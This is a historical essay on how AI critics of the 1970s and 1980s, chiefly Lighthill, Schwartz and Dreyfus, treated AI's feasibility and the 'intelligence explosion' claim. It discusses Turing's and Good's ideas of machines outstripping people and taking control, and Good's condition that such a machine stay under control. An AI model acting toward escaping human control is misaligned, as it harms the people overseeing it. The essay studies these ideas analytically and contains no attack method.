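# What AI's Critics of the 1970s and 1980s Said Would Follow If AI Succeeded

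## The takeoff claim and the ways a doubter can answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do by thinking. In the 1970s and 1980s, several well-known scholars argued that the attempt was failing, rested on a mistake about minds, or would take far longer than its practitioners promised. They included the mathematician James Lighthill, the computer scientists Jacob Schwartz and Joseph Weizenbaum, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and, at the end of the period, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. A reader can also ask each of them what would follow if they were wrong and AI succeeded.

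One answer to that question, already in print, was that machines as clever as people would soon become far cleverer, because they would take over the work of improving machines. This rapid rise far beyond human ability is usually called takeoff.

### Turing and Good

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. Turing judged that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, credits this passage with the idea that machines would move quickly from intelligence to rule. Because Turing only assumed that thinking machines were possible, a listener who thought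 the whole project absurd could follow the rest of the lecture without giving up that opinion.

Turing also kept the two matters apart in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said the wisest criticism of the phrase "electronic brain" was that "we do not at present know how this should be done". He agreed entirely, but expected someone to find out. A machine that could think, he went on, might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the upper hand by switching off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel humbled. He said pigs or rats might overtake us too, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He called the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote", because if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

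What Turing lacked was a mechanism to keep the process going. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codes, supplied one in 1959 and gave it its famous form a few years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a definition.
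2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers set out in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers argued that if people designed the first machine in the chain, and it can design something better than the best machine people can design, then it can design something better than itself. For the chain to continue, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and treats it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

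Whether there is a takeoff depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But the gains might shrink, and Chalmers gives the example of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. If they keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow, so there is no takeoff even though every machine is better than its designer.

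Good's argument also includes no timescale. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total time approaches four years as the doublings continue. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point. Either explosion could happen without the other, so someone can accept Good's argument without accepting that intelligence will rise quickly.

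Good's argument also has a gap at the start, because it begins with a machine already far more intelligent than people rather than one that only equals them. Chalmers argues that getting from human-level intelligence to that point requires the method that produced the human-level machine to be "extendible", meaning that improving the method yields a more intelligent machine. Programming and machine learning probably qualify. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not, because making the copy more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent.

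Good's paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not predicting doom. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation leaves out this condition, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* gives the full sentence. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

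### The AI the critics saw

The programs of the time gave little hint of such a machine. Most were what people now call symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols such as words, logical formulas or chess positions. Good, however, had expected a machine with "vast artificial neural circuitry", so the problems of symbolic AI did not necessarily count against his claim.

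Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), written for the main British funder of university science, describes the field's troubles. Robots moved coloured blocks about a table top and used a great deal of computer time to tell simple objects apart. Machine translation had cost enormous sums and produced very little. Programs did well only where programmers had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. The survey's best example is DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings and ranked the candidates by plausibility.

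Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program has 30 choices at each step, which is about the number of legal moves in a typical chess position by the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate (summarized in Hsu (2013), *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*). Two steps give 900 possible sequences, and six give 729 million. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs about twelve minutes for six steps, six hours for seven, and more than a week for eight. Making the computer a hundred times faster would let it search little more than one extra step in the same time.

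John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers in the field had recognized the problem from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. A chess program, for instance, needs procedures for choosing which lines of play to examine. McCarthy conceded that some colleagues had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and that inventors of grand general schemes had published predictions that failed.

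In the 1980s, commercial hopes for AI centered on expert systems, programs holding hundreds or thousands of rules that engineers had drawn from human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to *A History of AI*, it had saved the company $25 million a year, but it eventually needed 59 technical staff to maintain it and still fell behind the changing product line. Expert systems also failed outside their narrow domains.

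Funding for AI rose and fell with these hopes. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two long slumps, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, with smaller ones around them. Britain cut its AI research sharply after Lighthill's report, and DARPA, the American military research agency, reduced its support for academic work in 1973 and 1974. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter* dates the revival to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 and DARPA's Strategic Computing program a year later. By 1987 the market for specialized AI computers had collapsed. A critic in 1973 was writing about a field in retreat, but by 1985 the field was full of money and promises, so the same claim about AI's prospects could be conventional in one of those years and contrarian in the other.

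### Three doubts that look alike

A feasibility claim is about whether, how or when machines can match human intelligence, and a consequence claim is about what would happen if they did. The consequence claim that matters most for Good's argument is conditional takeoff, the claim that takeoff follows if people build human-level AI. Someone can accept it without expecting anyone to build human-level AI, just as an engineer can believe that a town will flood if its dam breaks and also believe that the dam is sound.

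Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but none had been built by then. That counts against his forecast, but not against his other claim, that a takeoff would follow if such a machine were built.

Sceptics differ in what they doubt about AI's feasibility, and some doubt only present methods. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote in 1949 that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem able to think for themselves. Hartree left open whether a machine could do so in principle, calling this "a stimulating and exciting question".

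Other doubts are about how soon human-level AI could arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He thought the right algorithms were still missing. He also thought the intelligence explosion deserved serious attention, which is consistent with his doubts about timing.

The strongest doubt is that the nature of machines or minds makes AI impossible in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, drawing on Gödel's theorem, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The theorem shows that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Someone who holds a view like Lucas's may see no point in asking what would follow if AI succeeded. But the question is practical for someone who doubts only the methods or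 the timing, because methods change and AI could still succeed later.

People easily move from one doubt to another, usually a stronger one. Turing thought this happened because a person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds each of them ugly, useless outside one limited purpose and monotonous in its behavior, and concludes that machines in general must be so, though the evidence supports a judgment only about the machines that person has seen. People can make the same mistake with the combinatorial explosion. It shows that a program cannot win by checking every possibility, but it does not prove that no program could ever reason well. Human chess players face the same branching tree of moves and cope with it somehow, so the explosion alone cannot rule out intelligence in anything.

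### Four answers

Whatever the reason for doubt, the question about consequences remains, and a doubter has roughly four ways to answer it.

One answer is to grant the conditional. A doubter can consistently say, "I do not think you will build it, but if you do, I expect takeoff," without taking a position on whether takeoff would be welcome. Good left that question open in his 1959 version of the claim, in which the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machine handled the problem.

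The doubter can also deny the conditional, but this takes a separate argument, because a reason to think human-level AI is far off is not a reason to think that machines would stop at the human level once they got there. Returns may diminish, as in the halving series above. Intelligence may have a ceiling, though Chalmers finds it implausible that the ceiling should be exactly at the human level. More intelligent systems may not be better designers, or intelligence may not be a single quantity that can grow. Chalmers replies to this last objection that the argument needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, and that raises other important abilities as it grows. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on which abilities increase together, and Chalmers allows that this question is far from trivial.

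Many critics do not discuss the takeoff claim. I. J. Good thought this was a mistake. In 1970 he wrote that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad", that people should start considering them, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. But a philosopher who asks whether a computer understands a story has no obligation to predict what AI would lead to, so leaving out the claim should not be read as accepting or denying it.

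The remaining answer is that the real harm comes from what people do with machines far less capable than they are, such as handing decisions over to them or automating weapons. This is a judgment about what deserves attention, and a critic can make it whether or not they believe in conditional takeoff. A critic who gives this answer may also have given one of the others, so the texts have to be checked for both.

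All of these answers begin with doubts about feasibility and then turn to consequences. Turing had met people who reasoned in the opposite direction. In his 1950 paper, he called this the "Heads in the Sand" objection to thinking machines: the consequences would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that machines cannot think. He wrote that few people put it so openly but that it affects most who consider the matter. He thought it probably affects intellectuals most, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. Dreadful consequences may be a reason to hope that nobody builds such machines, or to try to prevent it, but they are not evidence that it is impossible. Turing did not think the argument substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested that its holders needed consolation instead, perhaps from the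 transmigration of souls.

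## James Lighthill and Jacob Schwartz: the same doubt, different views of success

James Lighthill and Jacob Schwartz both came to AI from mathematics, and both thought the combinatorial explosion was a major reason AI programs failed outside narrow subjects. Schwartz also wrote about what success would bring and expected it to change history. Lighthill, writing about fourteen years earlier, chose not to look that far ahead.

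### Lighthill's three categories

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an opinion from outside the field and asked Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill (1972) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that he spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and he warns that the result is a "highly personal view".

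Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose:

- Category A is advanced automation, in which a machine takes over a particular job from people. Reading handwriting, translating, assembling products and proving theorems all belong here.
- Category C is the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system, so that researchers can compare the models with data from psychology and neurobiology.
- Category B is a bridge between A and C, which Lighthill also called "building robots". He meant machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, such as a program that moves coloured blocks about a table.

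Lighthill approved of category A, automation, and category C, brain modelling, with reservations about both. But automation was closely related to control engineering and computer science, and brain modelling to psychology and neurobiology, so neither needed a separate subject called AI. Only category B could hold the subject together, and he thought B was failing. He predicted that over the next 25 years the useful parts of the field would move into engineering and biology.

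Hopes for a machine with general intelligence rested mostly on category B. Lighthill was writing about research grants, but he attacked the part of AI that would probably have had to succeed before anyone could build Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### The case against a general-purpose robot

Lighthill's argument starts from the claim that the intelligence in existing programs came from people. The best chess programs of 1972 played about as well as a county club player in England. They scored each position with an evaluation function, a formula that weights measurable features of the position and adds them up. People had worked out the features and weights from their own knowledge of the game. The computer looked a few moves ahead and picked the line with the best score. Lighthill concluded that the machine added speed, reliability and "biddability" to human intelligence.

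Successful programs elsewhere had also depended on what people knew about one narrow subject. A general-purpose machine would need to handle knowledge about everything, and ideally to organize that knowledge itself. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion was again the obstacle, because the number of possible ways to group items of knowledge grows so quickly. For example, ten facts form about a thousand possible groups, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion.

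Lighthill's test case was a program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had revived many researchers' hopes. It conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table, carried out commands, and asked about any that were ambiguous or impossible. Lighthill admired the program, but he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about a tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the methods to a much wider one.

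Physical robots had done worse. Lighthill wrote that the engineering problems were formidable even for the kind of hand-eye coordination an octopus can learn. He added that intellect was only part of what makes people effective. He thought people with strong intellects but weak emotional drives do poorly in the world, because without feeling "there is no way of seeing which are the right problems".

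Lighthill doubted AI's methods and timing, but nothing in his survey rules out AI in principle. He called the general-purpose program "as remote as ever" and reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect such systems in the twentieth century. In one place he went further and suggested that clever software "may" never reproduce the brain's capacity to organize itself, but he didn't argue for this.

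### The replies

The Council published the survey with comments in the *Lighthill Report*, where the experimental psychologist N. S. Sutherland defended category B. He said the letter should stand for basic research, aimed at finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He also saw a scientific reason for building robots, because people do an enormous amount of processing before they give a computer tidy data. Researchers, he said, had not realized how messy most visual images are until they tried to make machines interpret the raw scene.

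Sutherland thought the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument against this work. Like McCarthy, he replied that researchers had long known about the problem and had heuristics to reduce it. He thought Lighthill's pessimism was "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how well these heuristics would work with a very large body of knowledge. That criticism is fair if Lighthill's argument is taken as a proof. Lighthill had only the weaker evidence that general methods had failed for twenty-five years, which was a reasonable basis for pessimism about the next few years but not for a verdict on AI as such.

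McCarthy's review made a similar complaint about the categories. He held that AI was mainly the study of the structure of information and of problem solving, independent of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. Chess, for example, seems to need look-ahead whether the player "is made of neurons or transistors". If this study is a subject in its own right, a program can teach researchers something without being useful to an engineer or a biologist, and Lighthill's test for category B was the wrong one.

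Lighthill and McCarthy also disagreed about what ordinary engineering had achieved. Lighthill cited an automatic landing system for aircraft as a success for conventional methods. Regulators required its failure rate to be below one in ten million. McCarthy answered that such a system has radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with potholes and perhaps cows, would need AI, he said. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would do better than Lighthill's "experienced amateur" by 1978.

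Although McCarthy defended the field, he also complained of its "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and writes a paper announcing it without working out which mechanisms made it possible.

The argument reached television in June 1973, in a BBC debate at the Royal Institution in London. According to AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a page from the University of Edinburgh's AI institute, Lighthill faced McCarthy, the neuropsychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. The billing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, mentioned that some people had once predicted robots able to "compete with - and even outstrip - human beings" by 2000, and presented this as a fading dream.

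McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (McCarthy, 1973), are a plan and may differ from what he said. He planned to argue that Lighthill could be refuted by showing that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments can answer them. He called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple case to learn from, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. He also wrote that making machines as intelligent as humans might take a long time, and asked why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years. So he and Lighthill were closer on timing than the debate format suggests.

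One line in the outline touches on the relation between people and intelligent machines, where McCarthy suggested that humans should perhaps keep the choice of which problems are worth solving to themselves "for the time being". This reads like an answer to Lighthill's point about emotion, because a machine doesn't need to know which problems matter if people tell it. McCarthy did not ask, there or in the review, what would happen once machines matched people.

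### What Lighthill said would follow from success

Lighthill did not say what would follow if AI succeeded, although he knew of the idea that machines might surpass people. He reported that "able and respected scientists" had written to him forecasting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machine intelligence beyond the human level by 2000. One described AI as another step in evolution. The people he thanked for their views include a "J. Good", who may be I. J. Good.

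He used these forecasts only to judge the forecasters. He argued that earlier predictions had failed, so readers should compare those predictions with what had happened before trusting new ones. He didn't ask whether machines that exceeded human intelligence would keep improving, or what they would do to the people around them.

Lighthill stopped at the end of the century because he regarded speculation beyond it as too uncertain to mention or to use as a basis for research decisions. He also doubted that general-purpose systems would arrive before then, so success fell outside the period he was willing to discuss. That limit was sensible for someone advising a council on grants, but it means we don't know whether he thought a takeoff would follow if AI succeeded.

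Lighthill made his remark about emotion to show that AI was harder than the enthusiasts supposed. He was describing a machine that reproduced only the intellectual part of a person and so could not tell which problems matter. Such a machine might seem unlikely to run the world, but Lighthill did not describe what a complete success would be like.

### Schwartz's argument

Schwartz was himself a computer scientist. According to Davis and Schonberg's memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, *Jacob Theodore Schwartz* (2011), he made his name in pure mathematics, founded the computer science department at New York University in 1969, and later worked on a design for a parallel computer with 16,000 processors. In the early 1980s he set up a robotics laboratory.

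His best-known work there concerned the "piano movers' problem" of determining whether an object can move continuously from a starting position to a target without hitting any obstacles. Schwartz and Micha Sharir found that if the object's degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways it can move) stay fixed, the computing time grows only polynomially as the obstacles become more complicated. For two discs moving among walls, for example, the time their method takes grows with the cube of the number of walls, so doubling the walls multiplies the time by about eight. But the time grows exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom.

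As a crude illustration, suppose a program tries 100 settings for each degree of freedom. An object sliding and turning on a floor has three, which makes a million arrangements, while an object moving freely in space has six, which makes a trillion. A robot arm with more than six joints has even more. Schwartz and Sharir used far subtler methods, but they also ran into exponential growth as they added degrees of freedom.

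Schwartz had therefore encountered the combinatorial explosion in his own research before he wrote about it. He gave his general assessment of AI in a technical report, *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and others date it to 1987, but J Bi Li Chan, who used it as the source text for *AI REDACTED* (2021), credits it as a New York University report of 1986.

The bookseller BooksDirect, describing a reissue of Schwartz's *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, defines AI as the attempt to build electronic systems with "a human or superhuman level of ability" in areas people traditionally regard as mental. By its account, researchers who believed in AI reasoned that the brain is a complicated electrochemical system that works much like a computer, and so is direct evidence that a mechanism can have a mind. The book considers three types of limit on AI.

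McCarthy, who had read Schwartz's paper and talked with him, gave more of the argument in his reply, *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987). He attributed to Schwartz the view that the combinatorial explosion is the main limit on AI programs. Schwartz had also criticized expert systems, including MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. As McCarthy understood him, Schwartz's remedy was to extract precise mathematical problems from AI's confused goals and find efficient algorithms for them, as his own group had done with obstacle avoidance. McCarthy was writing as an opponent and hedged this last point with "I think", so the wording may be blunter than Schwartz's own.

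It is unclear whether Schwartz thought AI impossible, distant or merely oversold. His remedy suggests he did not think it impossible, because he recommended it as a way "to make progress in AI". But a person can expect progress on useful pieces and still doubt that they will ever add up to a mind. In the conditional passage he wrote "if artificial intelligences can be created at all", which leaves the question open.

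There is better evidence that Schwartz thought it distant. *Artificial intelligence* (Kac, Rota and Schwartz, 1986), a chapter in a book of essays he published with the mathematicians Mark Kac and Gian-Carlo Rota, describes the researchers as "still far from their ultimate goal" of a computer-based analog of the human brain, though their work had produced useful results for computer science. Schwartz may not have written that sentence, but he put his name to the book in the same year as the report.

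Schwartz ran a computing office at DARPA from 1987 to 1989 and, according to an obituary reproduced in MacTutor's *Jacob T. Schwartz*, shifted its research away from AI. He could have done so because he thought AI was impossible, distant or simply a worse use of the money than other computing research, so the shift doesn't show which of these he believed. He was still interested in the subject, though, and in 1988 contributed an essay on neuroscience and AI to *Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*.

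The evidence suggests that Schwartz thought human-level AI was a long way off with the methods of his day, but that he left open whether anyone could build it, unlike the critics who held AI impossible in principle. He probably also thought expert systems were oversold.

### McCarthy's answer: search is not the main problem

McCarthy disagreed with Schwartz on two points, the first being whether AI would advance through sharp algorithms. The ideal case for that approach is nim, a game of removing objects from piles, in which a simple calculation gives the winning move without any search. McCarthy thought too few of the mechanisms of intelligence correspond to problems that mathematics can solve this way. His example was chess, where strong programs had come from lore about the game and from techniques their programmers had discovered by experience.

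His main example was alpha-beta, a way of skipping moves that cannot affect the decision. McCarthy found an early form of it in 1956. Suppose a program has examined one move and knows it can get a score of at least 5 that way. It turns to a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that holds it to 3. It can now drop the second move without examining any of the opponent's other replies, because they could only make that move worse. (The 5 plays the part of alpha, what the player can already secure. Beta is the matching limit for the opponent.)

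How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it tries the opponent's weak replies first, it may look through nearly all of them before it finds the one that rules out the move being considered. McCarthy wrote that a program that usually tries the best moves first needs to examine only about the square root of the number of final positions it would otherwise examine.

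With 30 choices at each of six steps, that cuts 729 million sequences to about 27,000. A computer that checks a million a second would finish in a few hundredths of a second instead of twelve minutes, or it could use the twelve minutes to look about twelve steps ahead instead of six. But the growth is still exponential. Each extra step now multiplies the work by about five and a half, on average, instead of 30, so at some depth the search will still be too large for the machine.

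McCarthy thought Schwartz was recommending the careful mathematical analysis practiced by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth had studied alpha-beta in detail but, in McCarthy's view, had mostly missed the point. He had assumed that the program tries moves in random order. McCarthy presumed he did so because that case was mathematically tractable, while the case that matters in practice, a good but imperfect order, was too hard to formulate. One practical aid to ordering was the "killer heuristic", which first tries moves that have worked in parallel positions. To do this, a program must recognize the "same move" in a different position, which requires information beyond the bare tree of possibilities.

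The second disagreement was about what held AI back. McCarthy said search was not the main difficulty. He distinguished the "heuristic" problem of how to search efficiently from the "epistemological" problem of how to express what a person in a given situation knows and could find out. He thought programs like MYCIN failed because programmers had written them in terms too narrow to state common-sense knowledge. A program that can represent blocks and their positions but not borrowing will never work out that a neighbour has the missing block, however many combinations it tries.

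This is a serious objection to Schwartz's diagnosis, and it extends what McCarthy had told Lighthill about representing knowledge. But the problems of representing knowledge and limiting search are partly connected. A richer vocabulary gives a program more to combine and so more to search, while good knowledge helps it ignore some possibilities. McCarthy's chess example shows the second effect, since a better sense of which moves are promising makes alpha-beta effective.

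McCarthy was generally more optimistic than Schwartz, but he thought Schwartz too hopeful about robotics, because Schwartz expected ordinary algorithms to solve most of its problems. McCarthy believed that robotics first needed conceptual advances in representing what a robot can know and needs to know about physical objects.

### The passage on superintelligence

In the notes, McCarthy disputes what the obstacles to AI are but does not discuss Schwartz's remarks on what would follow if AI succeeded. Those remarks are known in the literature on AI risk largely because Luke Muehlhauser quoted two sentences from them in a 2012 timeline of early writing on AI's dangers.

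Schwartz wrote that if AI is possible at all, there is "little reason to believe that initial successes could not lead ..." to artificial superintelligences (machines that far surpass people in nearly all intellectual work). He had in mind machines that would explore mathematical, scientific and engineering alternatives far faster than people, and would make plans and act on them with "equally overwhelming speed". Because people's near-monopoly of higher intelligence has been a basic fact of their history, he wrote, its end would clearly create "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history".

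In the first sentence, Schwartz wrote only that he saw little reason to rule out a swift takeoff. That is weaker than Good's "unquestionably", and strictly weaker than conditional takeoff, since a person could agree with Schwartz and think a takeoff no more than fairly likely. Schwartz went further than Good on speed, because Good's argument includes no timescale. He used the word "clearly" only for the economic and social upheaval that superintelligent machines would cause if they came.

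Schwartz didn't say in these sentences how the first successes would lead to superintelligence. Muehlhauser introduced them as a comment on "intelligence that can improve itself", but that is Good's mechanism, and Schwartz doesn't mention it here. The reading is natural, because the engineering alternatives his machines would explore could include designs for their successors. But his words would also fit people using the first machines to design better ones, or buying more and faster hardware. He also didn't say whether the combinatorial explosion, his main reason for doubting AI, would slow down a superintelligence too.

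Schwartz did not say whether the new history would be good. Muehlhauser quoted the two sentences without their context, so they show what Schwartz was willing to grant but not how much it mattered to him.

### "Even critics of AI"

Muehlhauser wrote that "even critics of AI like Jack Schwartz" saw the implications of self-improving machines. The plural is misleading, because Schwartz is the only critic he quotes on the point. Schwartz's example shows that a person could doubt AI's prospects and still expect enormous consequences from success, but it doesn't show that critics in general thought so. Lighthill shared much of Schwartz's reason for doubt but never addressed the question. Hubert Dreyfus, who also appealed to exponential growth, dismissed the worry.

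The word "even" also suggests that a concession from a critic should count for more than the same claim from an enthusiast. This is partly right, because Schwartz had no stake in making AI sound momentous and understood computers well enough to have an informed opinion about how far a fast machine might surpass people. But someone who thinks AI is far away can agree that it would transform the world without changing any plans, and may examine the claim less closely for that reason. The two sentences give an opinion about takeoff but no argument for it, so anyone who wants to know whether takeoff would follow has to go back to Good's reasoning and its assumptions.

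## Hubert Dreyfus: the danger is people who think like machines

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he began to attack AI. His first report, written in 1964, compared AI to alchemy. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, released the report the next year over vigorous objections from the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

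Dreyfus (1972) expanded the attack into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. Lighthill and Schwartz thought programs failed because they had too many possibilities to search. Dreyfus agreed that the possibilities multiply out of control, but he argued that people avoid this trouble because their bodies, needs and shared way of life let them tell what matters, which a program has no way to do. He also dismissed warnings that machines might soon improve themselves beyond human control.

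### From relevance to a way of life

Dreyfus's argument starts from an example by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, proposed giving the program enough common-sense geometry to infer this. Dreyfus replied that facts about size are not enough, because the situation determines how much they matter. If someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, it may well be about a writing pen.

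A program that understands language therefore has to recognize situations. It could look for telltale features, but every room has endless features, such as the temperature, the day of the week and the number of insects. At a social gathering people's clothes usually matter and the insects usually don't, but the program can use that fact only after it has recognized the social gathering. To do that, it needs the features that distinguish social gatherings from other human activities, so recognizing each context depends on already having recognized a wider one.

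Joseph Weizenbaum had proposed starting instead from the widest context, a shared culture, and working down to narrower ones. Dreyfus thought this did not remove the difficulty, because someone would still have to write out that context, the whole human way of life, as a set of facts. A programmer who tries to do so must set aside everything people take for granted, and then has no way to choose which facts to include. So the program must either move through wider and wider contexts forever or start from one that nobody can write down.

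Since people do understand each other, Dreyfus concluded that they start from a situation they are already in, carried over with slight changes from the moment before, rather than from neutral facts. In an example he took from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a man betting on a horse race reads in the obituaries that the mother of Smith, one of the jockeys, died yesterday, and for once he bets against the form. He notices the news, though he hasn't filed it under "horse racing", because he wants to pick a winner and knows what it is to strain for a win and how easily that effort can fail. A machine would find the death among all the other facts about Smith, including a second cousin's election as dogcatcher in another city, and would have to work out the likely effect of each one.

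Dreyfus thought much of this knowledge is skill, which depends on the body. Someone who expects water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither at first. Once milk comes to mind, they can recognize its other qualities, such as whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus took this as evidence that people grasp the whole first and fill in the details afterwards. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that the body supplies these expectations. To feel silk as silk, for example, a hand has to move in a certain way and be ready for a certain sensation. Learners begin a skill such as driving by following rules, and later the body takes over. Dreyfus saw no evidence that they keep following the same rules unconsciously.

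Dreyfus thought that people's needs determine what they notice, and that no one could list those needs in advance. People often discover what they needed only when they get it. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he sees his earlier life as having lacked her. Cultures also change what people need. A programmer can give a machine a fixed table of goals with a value for each, but Dreyfus thought a person's needs are never complete.

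### Four areas of intelligent activity

This argument does not count equally against every program. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas, with a different forecast for each.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and situation are irrelevant | Memorizing nonsense syllables; looking up words in a mechanical dictionary | Programs can do it |
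| Simple-formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe; proving theorems by a mechanical procedure | Success already, and more to come |
| Complex-formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities | Chess; go | Partial success, then serious difficulty |
| Nonformal: meaning and situation matter, and nobody has made them explicit | Translating ordinary language; solving riddles | No program can directly reproduce what adults do |

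Dreyfus's best example of simple-formal success was a program by the logician Hao Wang. An earlier program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had proved 38 of the 52 theorems of logic they tested it on. Wang's proved all 52 in less than five minutes, without the rules of thumb the earlier program relied on.

Chess was harder to classify. Its rules are exact, so nothing about the game is beyond a computer in principle. But Dreyfus thought strong players sense which part of the board is promising before they work through moves, and he considered that sense one of the nonformal abilities. He expected programs that tried to imitate it with explicit rules to run into difficulty "sooner or later". He said how far they could get first was an empirical question.

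In the meantime he recommended that people and machines work together. He thought a chess player who chose the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the moves there would be a formidable opponent. He also cited SAM, a theorem-proving program that had, with a mathematician's guidance, solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra.

Dreyfus argued that nonformal activity is more primitive than complex-formal activity, not a more complex version of it, since natural language comes before mathematics. In his view, researchers who improved their chess programs were therefore not getting closer to a program that could hold a conversation.

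### What Dreyfus denied and what he conceded

The book makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Dreyfus denied that anyone could program a digital computer directly with fully formed adult intelligence. He was less definite about whether this limit was permanent. He wrote at one point that discrete techniques cannot do it in principle, but at another that the human way of being in a situation is unprogrammable "in principle using presently conceivable techniques", which mixes a permanent limit with a temporary one. He also admitted that it is hard to prove success impossible without denying assumptions common to all science. He said that readers who would accept empirical evidence need only compare the predictions with the results.

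Dreyfus conceded that artificial intelligence in a wider sense was possible. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, using components sufficiently like those of a human being. The physics, chemistry and neurophysiology of the day were not advanced enough, but he thought that in the long run nondigital machines might deal with the everyday world, provided they were in a situation, as people are. So, unlike critics who thought no machine could have a mind, he had a definite idea of what success would look like.

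Dreyfus's case against digital computers also has a gap. He accepted that they can in principle simulate an analogue device if a precise mathematical function relates its input to its output, and he was willing to grant that the nervous system, as a physical object, has such a function. If both are right, a programmer might simulate a brain through its physics without writing down facts about playpens. Dreyfus answered that such a description would be incredibly complex, that nobody had found one, and that it would describe energy, not meaning. The complexity is a practical obstacle. The point about energy may be a good reason to doubt that the simulation would explain intelligence, but it doesn't show that the simulation would behave stupidly.

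Dreyfus left open whether a "child computer" could begin with a few fixed responses and develop from there by learning. The question, he wrote, "takes us beyond present psychological understanding and present computer techniques". He doubted it could, because he did not see how a baby's fixed responses to things such as smiles could develop into an adult's flexible ones, and because the psychologist Jean Piaget's work suggested to him that learning needs the same abilities as mature intelligence. This part of the book matters most for programs that learn. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how people are citing Dreyfus again in arguments over whether today's language models refute or vindicate him.

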